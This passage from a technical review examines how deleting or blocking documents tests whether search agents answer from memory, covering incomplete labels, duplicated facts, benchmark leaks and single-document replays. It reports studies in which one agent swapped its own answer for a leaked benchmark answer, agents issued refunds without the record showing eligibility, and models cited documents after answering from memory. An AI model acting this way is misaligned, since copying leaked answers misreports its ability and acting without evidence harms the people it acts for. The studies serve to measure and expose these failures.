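| GPT-5-nano, medium | 28.0 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5-nano, high | 27.3 | 19.0 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, low | 31.5 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium | 33.8 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, high | 35.3 | 24.0 | 70.0 | 0.8 |

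At low effort, useless search did no harm. The models stopped searching, answered from memory about as often as they did closed-book, and abstained on many of the rest. At high effort, GPT-5-mini kept searching until it ran out of calls in 70% of runs, and it scored 11 points lower than it did closed-book. It answered correctly in 80% of the runs it finished. The documents were too unrelated to contain plausible wrong answers, so most of the loss probably came from failing to stop searching.

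Nearly all the closed-book successes were on HotpotQA, so the result may not apply to harder questions. But it shows that an agent can score lower when it searches without the evidence available than when it answers closed-book, even if nothing misleads it.

Other agents failed differently when given the same irrelevant documents. Search-R1 gave wrong answers in 79.2% of runs. DR-Tulu, a model trained to write long research reports, didn't use the required answer format in 36.1% of runs, compared with 10.8% when the documents were reliable.

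Several of the models in the blocked-search experiment also tend to search for too long. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 multi-step questions that have no valid answer, with at most eight searches per question. The models received no system prompt, with or without search, so differences in instructions can't explain the results. Kimi-K2.6 used up its searches without answering on 33.9% of questions, Kimi-K2.5 on 40.4%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 47.0% and GLM-5.1 on 50.4%. GPT-5.4 did so on 0.1%, but it gave an unjustified answer to 72.7% of the questions.

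Longer questions made the problem worse. Kimi-K2.6 ran out of searches on 15.5% of two-step questions and 63.3% of five-step ones. BrowseComp questions often have more than five clues.

Search also made some correct responses wrong on questions that can't be answered, where the correct response is to explain why. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 31.6% of the time without search and 17.0% with it, and Kimi-K2.6 went from 36.8% to 24.0%. These correct responses are refusals rather than remembered facts, but their rates follow the same pattern as the blocked scores.

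The forced final answer in *LiveBrowseComp* may not produce an answer in every run of this kind. In a second experiment, Pagadala and colleagues ran Nemotron as a search agent on 26 questions and put a passage containing the answer into its system message before it started. They let it search for up to 20 rounds, then removed its tools and asked it to answer. In 19 of 51 runs, it searched until the limit and then returned no text.

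Nemotron answered correctly in only 21 of the 51 runs with the search tool. Without the tool, it had answered the same questions correctly in 93 of 104 attempts with the same passages. Part of the gap may come from where the passages appeared, because in a smaller test Nemotron did worse when they were in a system message than in a user message. Qwen3.5 did about equally well with the tool (44 of 50 runs correct) and without it (89 of 100).

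Some answers were marked wrong only because of their formatting. The scoring program rejected answers in bold type, and accepting them would have given Nemotron 25 correct runs instead of 21. In a separate test of the scoring, all 800 responses from a small model contained the right answer, but the program rejected those that ended with a source label. It accepted 154 of the 400 responses to prompts without a wrong suggestion and none of the 400 to prompts with one, because the suggestion made the model add a label every time. *LiveBrowseComp* uses a judge model, which is less likely to make this mistake, but a run that ends without an answer still counts as wrong. The paper doesn't report how many blocked runs ended that way.

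### Conditions that would separate the explanations

The existing scores can't show how much each explanation contributed. The simplest additional test would repeat the closed-book run with the search agent's instructions, adapted for a model without tools. It needs no searching, and if the closed-book score dropped sharply, instructions would account for much of the loss. Other tests would change one feature of the blocked run at a time:

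| Change to the blocked run | Explanation it tests | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Use the closed-book instruction to make a best guess | Instructions | Fewer abstentions and more correct answers |
| Return random documents instead of hard negatives | Misleading pages | Fewer wrong answers and more correct ones |
| Stop the search after a few rounds and open the answer field for the agent | Unfinished runs | Fewer empty responses and more correct answers |
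| Tell the agent that supporting documents may be missing | Reasonable doubt | Fewer abstentions and more remembered answers |

The last message would need careful wording. Chandradevan and colleagues used one that already said the index might not contain the information, which should have made a failed search less of a reason to abstain. Yet the Qwen models abstained almost every time they saw it, presumably because they took it as a cue to give up. A better message would say that a missing document is no evidence against an answer, and would let the agent choose whether to answer or abstain.

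Another useful test would be to run the model without a search tool, giving it the closed-book instructions and the passages it read during a blocked run. If it still missed questions that it had answered correctly closed-book, the passages themselves would be causing the errors. If it answered those questions correctly again, the cause would more likely be the search instructions or the process of searching.

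Experimenters could also ask the agent for its best answer and a confidence rating before its first search. They could then see whether it had the correct answer to begin with, and whether it mainly gave up answers it was unsure of, as the Bayesian account predicts. The request might change how the agent searches, so some runs should leave it out.

Changing one feature at a time could miss causes that work together. Removing the hard negatives might not help an agent that is still instructed not to guess. Misleading pages can also lengthen searches. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents fail when they use tools, tested agents with and without key evidence, and with and without added distracting records. When the evidence was available, the distracting records led a DeepSeek agent to make an average of 1.65 more information requests per case, and a GLM agent 0.67 more. A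 blocking experiment could vary the instructions and the documents in the same way, giving four conditions. It should count correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions and unfinished runs separately for each condition.

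## When too little or too much is removed

An evidence-blocking ablation is reliable only if it removes the right documents. If it leaves in a page that states the answer, the agent may find that page, and its correct answer will look as if it came from memory. If it removes too many documents, the agent also loses ones it needed for other reasons, and its mistakes may have little to do with the missing evidence.

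The usual benchmark checks don't show that a list of answer-supporting documents is complete. Chen and colleagues checked that the labeled documents in BrowseComp-Plus are enough to answer the questions, but a blocking experiment requires that the rest of the library is not enough to answer them.

### Supporting documents without labels

In BrowseComp-Plus, missed evidence is most likely to be among the hard negatives. These came from searches for parts of each question, so some could easily support a clue. Chen and colleagues describe no check that they lack the answer. The annotators only had to gather enough evidence to answer each question, not every page that supports the answer. *From Crawled to Published* left the hard negatives out of its test collection because they "cannot be verified as non-contributing".

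Labels can miss evidence that is enough to answer a question. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examined searches for questions asked during a conversation. When a search returned no labeled evidence, the study used a judge model to assess whether the results were still enough to answer from. They were judged sufficient in 28% of cases with a keyword search and 72% with a hybrid search method. To check the judge, the study gave such results from three search methods to Qwen3-4B, a small model, which answered between 62% and 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% of the same questions without documents. A search tool that is good at finding labeled evidence is presumably also good at finding evidence that annotators missed, so incomplete labels may matter most for the strongest agents.

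The chance that annotators find every supporting document falls quickly as the number of documents grows. If six documents state an answer and annotators find each one independently with 90% probability, they will find all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

Missing labels can't explain the main result in *LiveBrowseComp*, because an overlooked document would normally raise the score under blocked search. No model answered more than 9.4% of questions correctly in that condition, so leftover documents can't have supplied more answers than that. Missing labels are a more serious problem when an agent keeps most of its accuracy after a deletion, because the experimenter then has to find out whether the agent remembered the answers or read them in documents that should have been deleted.

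### Copies of a fact

Documents often repeat a fact, and a label may cover only one of the places where it appears. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of such incomplete labels in long illustrated documents in October 2026.

Claude, Anthropic's model, was the annotator. For each question, it identified the facts needed for the answer and searched the document for every place that established one of them on its own. A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing, so "fully 92%" is a strict copy of "92%", while "about a third" is only a loose copy of 33%. In the main test sample, 19.5% of 154 questions had a strict copy outside the location the benchmark had labeled. Copies were most common in financial reports, affecting 14 of 26 questions in a larger sample, and rare in tutorial slides, affecting 1 of 24.

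Two human reviewers rechecked 30 of the questions without seeing Claude's labels. They confirmed all 15 that Claude had marked as having copies, but found copies for 2 of the 15 it had marked as having none. Correcting for such misses raises the estimate to between 30% and 33%, although a correction based on 15 questions is very uncertain. The benchmark also labeled the wrong page for 12 of 220 questions, and deleting the labeled page for one of those would not remove the fact.

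For the removal experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave models six pages at a time and covered text with gray boxes. They first covered only the labeled location, then every location that the annotation had found. The table covers questions whose fact had a copy in the six pages and which the model answered correctly when nothing was covered:

| Model | Questions | Still correct, labeled location covered | Still correct, all locations covered | Correct after the first, wrong after the second |
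|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

The last column shows how often an incomplete removal would have misled the experimenter. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the labeled location was covered, but not when every known copy was. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the loss of text in general doesn't explain why those answers failed.

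Some answers survived even the full removal. Yuan and colleagues also tested facts that seemed to appear only once, and examined the cases where InternVL3 or GPT-6.1 Sol still answered correctly with that one location covered. They excluded questions that the model could answer without the document. In 22 of the 30 remaining cases, the fact was still somewhere in the six pages, for example in a picture or in figures from which the model could work it out. Another three were guesses. Only five, all from GPT-6.1 Sol, seemed to come from memory of the published source. Treating every surviving answer as a sign of memory would therefore have been wrong in most cases.

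Because of these survivors, the masking failed the researchers' own validity check for both models. If anything, the leftover facts make the percentages in the last column too low, because an answer that survives both removals doesn't count toward them.

The researchers chose the pages these models read and included a copy in every set, whereas a search agent would have to find the copy first. That may not be hard, since for half of the questions with a copy on another page, a keyword search of the document returned both the labeled page and a copy in its top five results. The numbers in the table are also small, and the questions were not a random sample.

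Yuan and colleagues also tried to find the copies automatically. A model read the labeled location, wrote down the fact and its key words or numbers, and checked other passages for the same fact. After a reviewer corrected the scoring, 68% of the pages the model flagged contained a copy, but it found only 55% of the pages that did. Covering what it found still had 78% of the effect of covering every annotated copy in each of the three models compared.

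A cruder method covered every passage containing one of the key words or numbers. It removed the answers at least as well as the more selective method, but it covered three times as much text, and only 27% of the extra passages contained a copy. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the questions whose fact had no copy, compared with 3.3% for the selective method. In a search experiment, deleting every document that mentions the answer would likewise leave few copies but remove many unrelated documents.

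### Clues that remain

An agent may not need a page that states the answer. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Qwen3-4B answered 23% to 30% of questions correctly when the judge had rated the search results insufficient. The judge may have missed some answers, but the model could also have combined partial evidence with what it already knew.

A page can help a model recall an answer that the page doesn't contain. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), which tests ways of measuring how much each document contributes to an answer, found gold documents in BrowseComp-Plus that lack the answer, some of which still led certain models to give it. In a blocking experiment, then, a correct answer can depend on a document for clues and on the model's memory for the final step.

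Search results can also reveal the contents of a page the agent can't open. If an experimenter blocks access to the Harrowmere council page but leaves it in the index, the agent may still see the title "Ines Toller's library to become a brewery" in the search results. The extracts in BrowseComp-Plus reveal even more. Chen and colleagues found that for 86.5% of questions, the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document include the answer. The experimenter therefore has to delete titles, extracts and any saved copies of old results as well as the pages themselves.

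On the live web, a page's address can contain a clue. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a LessWrong post, discusses shopping sites that automatically turn search queries into new pages. If an agent searches for its guess about a test question, the guess can become part of a web address, where a later agent may find it.

### Deleting only the gold documents

An experimenter can avoid removing too much by deleting only the gold documents. In BrowseComp-Plus, this leaves about half of each question's evidence documents in the index.

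The choice of which documents to delete changes what the experiment tests. After a gold-only deletion, the agent can still identify the Harrowmere library, so if it names Ines Toller, it probably supplied the name from memory. After a full deletion, which removes all the evidence documents, the agent may not be able to identify the library. A wrong answer could then mean that it didn't know the architect or that it never worked out which building the question meant.

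Running both versions would separate these effects. Let *B*<sub>gold</sub> be accuracy after deleting only the gold documents and *B*<sub>all</sub> accuracy after deleting all the evidence documents. The total drop is then:

*F* − *B*<sub>all</sub> = (*F* − *B*<sub>gold</sub>) + (*B*<sub>gold</sub> − *B*<sub>all</sub>)

The first part is the accuracy lost when the agent can no longer read the answer. The second is the further loss when it also can't read the documents that lead to the answer, including pages that matter only because they suggest the next query. A large second part would mean that agents often remember the answer once the documents have shown them what to look for. A closed-book score could underestimate this knowledge, because the model has to identify the subject from the question alone.

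However, the gold-only version relies more heavily on accurate labels. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* illustrates the three kinds of document with a question about how old a woman's mother was when the woman was born. The gold document gives the mother's age as 21, an evidence document helps identify a businessman mentioned in the question, and a hard negative mentions his 21-year-old twins. If a page states the answer but an annotator labels it only as evidence, a gold-only deletion leaves it in the index. A full deletion removes it, and so protects against some labeling mistakes as well as against clues.

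### One deletion for every question

*LiveBrowseComp* used one reduced index for every question. This is simple, but each agent then searches without thousands of documents collected for other questions.

Most of those documents have nothing to do with the question being tested, but some do. Suppose another question asks who designed a brewery in the next town. The page that names the brewery's architect supports that question and is a hard negative for the Harrowmere one. If the experimenter deletes it from the shared index, the Harrowmere agent loses a tempting wrong answer, and its blocked score may rise. If the page instead contained background that helped the agent identify the right building, deleting it might lower the score.

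A shared deletion also has an advantage when a page labeled as evidence for one question supports another question it wasn't labeled for, because the deletion removes the page for both. Filtering the results for each question separately, as Chandradevan and colleagues did with Wikipedia, leaves the page available for the second question.

Nobody seems to have measured how much this choice matters in BrowseComp-Plus. Anyone with the labels could count how many of each question's hard negatives are evidence for another question. If very few are, the two methods should give nearly the same scores. If many are, the experimenter could run the affected questions with both methods.

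### A library built around its own questions

All the documents in BrowseComp-Plus come from searches about its own questions, so after the evidence is deleted, an unusually large share of the remaining pages match some of a question's clues. An agent searching an ordinary collection that lacked the answer would probably find fewer of these partial matches and more irrelevant pages. The blocked scores in *LiveBrowseComp* may therefore not apply to ordinary searches that fail.

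*Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) enlarged the search corpus with 900,000 pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, and treated them all as distractors. This is a reasonable way to make searching harder, but any of the new pages could support an answer, so a blocking experiment on the enlarged corpus would need new labels to identify the ones that do.

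Moving the questions to an existing collection is more realistic but requires far more checking. In *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix* (August 2026), Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues moved BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a very large collection that Nvidia assembled to train language models. They divided each question into the facts needed to answer it and kept only the 57 of 830 questions for which ClimbMix supported every fact.

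After the move, the strongest agent tested made 63% more searches and found only 21.4% of the labeled evidence, down from 84.3%, but its accuracy fell by only five percentage points. This suggests that an agent can do well after finding only a small part of the available support, although this one may also have remembered some answers.

The October version, *CMASS*, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol found only 12.1% of the labeled documents on average, but those documents covered 75.5% of the facts, and it answered most of the questions correctly. So an experimenter could delete most of the supporting documents and still leave enough for the agent to answer.

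The number of labeled documents per question varies enormously between collections that use BrowseComp questions. The figures for the Wikipedia version come from *CORE* (2026), a study of search methods for research agents:

| Collection | Questions | Documents | Labeled documents per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,195 | 6.1 |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 6,083,989 | 1.7 |
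| ClimbMix version | 80 | 553,240,576 | 143 |

The labels don't mean quite the same thing in each collection, but the counts also depend on how thoroughly people searched for relevant documents. If a library of 100,000 documents contains six relevant ones per question, six million Wikipedia articles are unlikely to contain fewer than two. Deleting only the pages labeled as relevant in Wikipedia would probably leave a lot of supporting evidence behind.

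For ClimbMix, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had a model write four to eight queries for each fact and judged up to 40 of the resulting documents. They then checked the documents that their three test agents had found and added another 482 labels for the 80 questions. In 433 of those cases, only one of the three agents had found the document, so a fourth agent would probably find more supporting documents that nobody has labeled. The researchers also skipped about 19,200 documents the agents had found because they didn't contain certain phrases, and some of these could easily contain support in different words.

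Even if labelers had a 99% chance of finding each supporting document, they would find all the documents for a question with 143 of them only about 24% of the time. Copies also make it harder to remove all the evidence. In ClimbMix, 39.6% of documents have at least one duplicate or near-duplicate, but only 3% have an exact one, so deleting only exact copies would leave most copies in place. The labels do include near-duplicates that repeat the evidence.

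The same labels could also lead an experimenter to delete too much. A document gets a label if it supports any fact used to justify the answer, and about 11% of the labels for the BrowseComp-Plus questions mark documents that only help rule out a different answer. Deleting those could make a wrong answer look better, which is a different effect from hiding the right one. The public labels don't show which documents state the answer, so an outside researcher can't easily delete only those. But a shared deletion would do little other damage, because it would remove at most 11,450 documents, or about 0.002% of the collection.

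Researchers would need to check each question that failed to transfer before using it in a blocked condition. ClimbMix lacks some of the evidence for these questions, but it may still contain the correct answers. A question can fail because one confirming detail is missing or because the checkers couldn't rule out another answer.

### Blocking sites on the live web

On the live web, researchers can block sites or filter results by date, but they can't remove every page that states a fact. They have mostly used blocking to prevent search-time contamination, a related problem in which an agent's search returns material from the benchmark it is taking, such as a copy of the question with its answer.

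*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on HLE, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The agents retrieved copies of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer and then replaced it with the one in the leaked copy. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's data previews.

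When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Since so few questions were affected, this would lower the overall HLE score by about half a point at most. They also ran the agents without search, with only Hugging Face, and with only pages dated before the benchmark's release. On HLE and SimpleQA, blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy much less than turning search off did. The date limit also lowered scores, but its effect is hard to interpret. It can remove too much, because it excludes legitimate new pages along with leaked answers, and too little, because it can miss undated pages, whether old or new.

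Blocking a site, like deleting documents, changes the rest of the search, and it also removes any useful pages on that site. The 15% drop includes these effects as well as the loss of the leaked answers. Chance also affects the drop, because an agent that found a leaked copy once might not find it again even without a block. Repeating the affected questions with no block, and again with an unrelated site blocked, would show how much of the drop comes from the leak.

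Anthropic handled leaks in two ways when it corrected the BrowseComp scores in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety. For a group of agents working together, an improved detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic updated its list of blocked sites and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.87 points instead of 0.24. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions.

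Marking an answer wrong penalizes the agent for finding a leak, even if it would have answered correctly without it. Blocking it and running the question again tests whether the agent can succeed without the leak, although the second attempt may draw on memory or on a leak that the new blocks missed.

Leaked material doesn't always help. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between finding a link to a benchmark site, the text of a question, and the question with its answer. They tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. The agent found the answer on the web for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions.

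In 769 cases on MedMCQA where the agent found a leaked answer, its current answer was right 19% of the time before it found the leak and 79% of the time one step later. The first figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted steps without an answer as wrong. Finding only a link to a benchmark site had no consistent effect, with higher scores on four question sets and lower scores on the other two. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but they compared different questions instead of blocking the leaks, so differences in difficulty could affect this estimate.

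Their small test of Google's Gemini Deep Research is a good example of overdetermined answers. On 100 medical exam questions, Gemini visited pages containing both the question and the answer 60% of the time. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could answer nearly all the questions without the leaked pages.

Restricting an agent to trusted sites doesn't solve the problem either. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search a selected set of sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same exam questions. But it found leaked answers to 78% of the questions in PubMedQA, which come from PubMed articles.

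### Checking a removal

Before running the experiment, researchers can check the reduced index for evidence they failed to remove. For example, they can give a separate search agent each question with its correct answer and ask it to find supporting documents. Because the agent has the answer, it can search for that answer by name. The researchers then delete whatever support the agent finds and repeat the search until nothing new turns up. Using several different agents would be better than using one, since the documents found by the three agents on ClimbMix overlapped little.

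Searching the index for the answer's exact wording takes less work but is less reliable. In the documents that Yuan and colleagues studied, none of the relevant pages contained the answer's wording for 46% of questions, so this search would miss them. Short answers can match unrelated pages. A search for "21" finds text about the businessman's twins as well as the mother's age, so someone has to read the matches before deleting them.

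Experimenters can test for over-removal by deleting the evidence for a random half of the questions and running the agent on the other half. Those questions still have all their own evidence, so the agent's accuracy on them should stay close to its full-access score. If accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, the deletion is damaging searches it was not meant to affect. Experimenters can then swap the halves to test the remaining questions.

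After the run, the experimenter can use the transcripts to trace where each correct answer under blocked search first appeared, much as *LiveBrowseComp* did for search queries. If an answer first appeared in a search result, the deletion probably missed a document.

A judge model can help find leaked answers that are worded differently. Wang and colleagues' judge found 83.3% of the leaked answers that human annotators had identified in one set of questions, with no false alarms. The judge should also check the transcripts of wrong answers, because an agent may retrieve a leftover document and ignore it. Checking only correct answers and discarding every question with a leak would make the blocked score too low. It is better to delete the leftover documents and rerun all the affected questions, whether the agent got them right or wrong.

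## Removing single documents and single records

Deleting all the supporting documents can't show which of them an answer depended on, so an experimenter can delete a single document and see what the agent does without it. The result applies only to that run, because the agent might get the same information from a different page in another run.

### Deleting one document and replaying the run

*Bridge Evidence* removes each document that an agent read, one at a time. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and answers HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia. It can search up to four times and sees at most ten paragraphs per search. The researchers chose 1,000 questions whose supporting articles a keyword search could find, and recorded a normal run on each.

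The researchers then took one set of results from a recorded run, deleted one paragraph and gave the agent the rest. Everything before that point stayed the same, but from there on the agent wrote new queries and a new answer. They repeated this for each paragraph at each step. They compared every replay with the original run on how well the answer matched the correct one, how well the next query found the labeled supporting paragraphs, and how many turns the agent took.

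In one example, the agent must find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who passed bills on global warming. Its first search returns a passage naming Linda Lingle as the sixth governor, from 2002 to 2010. The passage doesn't mention her party, so a model couldn't answer the question from it alone. But the agent uses Lingle's name in its next query and finds the party. The researchers call a document like this bridge evidence. In BrowseComp-Plus, it would count as an evidence document but not a gold one.

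The example is less clear-cut than it looks. The paper gives no replay scores for it, and mentions elsewhere that the agent's first search also showed that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. If that fact came from a separate passage, deleting the passage about Lingle's term would have left her name and party in the results.

To see whether ordinary measures of relevance would pick out such documents, the researchers also gave each document by itself to a reader model. They measured how much it improved the reader's answer compared with having no document. This is the document's static usefulness, while its causal usefulness is a combined score from the three replay measures. Over 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between the two was −0.026, so they were practically unrelated. The observations divide as follows:

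| | Removing it hurt the run | Removing it made no difference or helped |
|---|---|---|
| Helped the reader by itself | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Did not help the reader | 35.7% | 61.0% |

The 35.7% are the bridge documents, which were useful only through what they led to. As the researchers point out, this figure adds little to the correlation. Only 3.3% of observations showed any static usefulness and 36.9% showed causal usefulness, so 35.6% would fall in the bridge group even if the two were unrelated.

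The static measure also varied too little to be a good test. The reader's average score was 0.017 out of 1 with a document and 0.012 without, since one paragraph rarely answers a question that needs two. The researchers therefore tried a second version that replaced the reader with the relevance scores of two search methods. The correlation was again close to zero, and the bridge group made up 27.2% of the observations, but this version left out the 59% of observations on which the two search methods didn't clearly agree.

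### What the combined score counts

The researchers rescaled each of the three replay measures to run from 0 to 1 and added them up. Going from a perfect answer to a completely wrong one changes the score by 0.5, and each extra turn changes it by 0.2. A document therefore counts as useful if removing it adds one turn, even if nothing else changes. It would also count as useful if removing it turned a wrong answer into a right one but added three turns, because the extra turns change the score by 0.6 and the better answer changes it by only 0.5. So the 35.7% is not the share of documents on which the answers depended.

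On average, deleting a document slightly improved both the answer and the next query, so many deletions must have helped. Some of the improvements and declines may be noise. The researchers turned off random sampling but didn't report any replays with nothing deleted, which would have shown how much runs vary on their own.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting model on 354 questions with news articles, removing one article at a time and rerunning the unchanged prompts as a control. Across 1,303 removals, changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the model's written reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). The reasoning is therefore a poor guide to which article influenced a forecast, and reading it can't replace a removal test.

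*Bridge Evidence* also tests whether documents help by supplying names to search for, as in the Lingle example. Names concentrated in the supporting paragraphs appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, versus 1.5% for names found only in other paragraphs. The difference fits this explanation, but the researchers couldn't tie the effect to the bridge documents. Under a stricter cutoff for causal usefulness, the agent reused 3.2% of the names in bridge documents and 4.5% of those in documents that seemed useless on both measures. Bridge documents contain many irrelevant names, which may hide the effect of the few that matter.

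All these results come from one small model with one prompt. A larger model might already know that Lingle governed Hawaii in 2005 and search for her immediately, in which case removing the passage that the small model needed would make no difference.

### When two documents can replace each other

Testing documents one at a time can also give the wrong answer about a pair. Suppose a model answers correctly with documents A and B, and an experimenter removes each of them alone and then both together:

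| What the answer requires | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Both A and B | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Either A or B | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Neither | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Only removing both documents together distinguishes the third row from the last, because removing either one alone gives the same result in both rows. This is the redundancy problem that Mueller describes. Adding up the effects of the single removals doesn't help, because the total is zero when either document is enough and two lost answers when the model needs both.

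Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, tested both kinds of removal. Their models didn't search. Each received five passages and had to answer a question from them. Jain and Vedam then picked one passage, where possible one that the model reported using and that came from a labeled supporting article. They removed it, replaced it with a passage that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it. These are the percentages of correct answers:

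| Model and question set | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 58.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 54.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 69.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 67.0 |

Qwen3-8B answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any passages, so removing one well-chosen passage caused most of the accuracy loss that removing all five did.

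Replacing the passage lowered the score about as much as removing it, so most of the loss came from the missing evidence. Qwen3-8B scored 35.4% whether the new passage was random, similar to the question or similar to the passage it replaced. This is some evidence that similar passages are no more misleading than random ones, but the test used only about 99 questions, and the model couldn't run further searches based on a misleading passage.

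Adding a second copy of the passage hardly changed accuracy, but it sometimes changed which passages the model reported using. In one case, Qwen3-8B gave the same correct answer, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. Jain and Vedam attribute such changes to the copy. Their measure of change can't go below zero, though, so any variation between runs would also look like an effect.

The joint test used 51 HotpotQA questions for which the model had received at least two supporting passages. Removing one passage lowered the average score for word overlap with the correct answer by 0.205, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493.

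These averages make joint dependence look more common than it was. If half the questions depended only on A and half only on B, each single removal would cause half the loss of the joint removal, even though no question depended on both. The removals therefore have to be compared within each question. On 10 of the 51 questions, removing both passages caused a larger loss than either single removal. Averaged over all 51, the extra loss was only 0.046.

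The clearest cases are seven questions that the model answered correctly with either passage removed but not with both removed. In one, it had to identify a book series from articles on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. It named the right series when it had either article and a different one when it had neither. The passages worked as substitutes, since the model needed only one of them, although Jain and Vedam call such passages complementary.

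Losing a full point on each of those seven questions would be enough to bring the average extra harm to 0.137. The actual average is much lower, so on some of the other questions, removing both passages probably did less harm than removing one. This could happen if one passage without its partner led the model to a wrong answer. Removing all the evidence can therefore also miss an effect that removing a single passage would show.

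Testing every combination of documents soon becomes impractical. A BrowseComp-Plus question with six evidence documents has 63 possible removals, and each needs several runs. It would take fewer runs to delete all six first, then delete groups of documents that state the same fact, and test single documents only where those results leave a question open.

### Withholding a record before an action

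Removal tests can also show whether an agent needs evidence before it acts. *From Evidence to Action* introduces SafeActBench, a set of tasks in which agents look up invented records and then take actions such as refunding a duplicate charge. Before issuing that refund, the agent should confirm that the charge is a duplicate and is eligible for a refund.

The researchers took 43 tasks that call for a single action and withheld one decisive record from each, without changing the instructions or the available tools. For 22 of the tasks, they also made a separate version with the record changed to rule out the action. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in software made for that model.

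Withholding the record lowered the probability of acting by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, depending on the model, but the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. A contradictory record lowered the probability more, by 54.5 to 70.0 points.

In 65 of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, it had already called the tool that would normally return that record. Agents also called this tool more often when the record was missing. DeepSeek's average rose from 1.12 to 2.57 calls, and Qwen's from 1.30 to 2.26. The logs don't show whether an agent had asked for the exact record, or noticed that it was missing, before it acted.

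The agent may also have acted without waiting for the answer, in which case withholding the record couldn't have stopped it. In the benchmark's main test, where all the records were available, agents that acted in single-action tasks did so before gathering the required evidence 37.0% to 66.9% of the time.

Two variants suggest that agents often overlook missing evidence. In one, the researchers showed the agent the relevant tool responses directly, still without the missing record. In the other, the person requesting the action claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. These are the numbers of runs, out of 43, in which each agent acted:

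| Model | Record withheld | Tool responses shown directly | Requester vouches for the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 | 18 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 | 13 | 6 |

The requester's assurance made agents much less likely to act, the opposite of what a dishonest requester would want. The assurance may have drawn their attention to the gap, or they may have distrusted a claim they couldn't verify. Showing the responses directly had a smaller effect, and only Qwen's change was clearly larger than chance. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect on any of the three.

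A search agent that loses its evidence may still answer a question correctly from memory. But an agent can't recall whether an invented charge is eligible for a refund, so if it issues the refund without the record that shows eligibility, it is assuming the charge is eligible. It may still choose the right charge and amount, because the record determines only whether to go ahead. Even if the refund turns out to be allowed, the agent had no basis for issuing it.

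An agent's answer may still be good if it remains correct after a document is deleted, but in SafeActBench an agent that still acts after a decisive record is removed has made a mistake. Not every agent that refrained from acting behaved correctly, because it should first have looked for the missing information, and some runs without an action ended in an invalid response.

### Removing the sources an answer cites

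The obvious removal test for an answer that cites a document is to delete that document and ask again. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a faithful citation and the term post-rationalization, which means that a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite.

Their often-quoted figure of up to 57% post-rationalized citations comes from an earlier version of the test by Khan and Bhuyan. That version copies a few words of the answer into another passage instead of removing text. The model was Command R+, which its developer trained to answer with citations. When the words were added to a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited, it then cited that passage in 57% of cases, compared with 12% for a random passage. These percentages cover only the cases in which the model repeated its original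 statement, about two thirds of the total.

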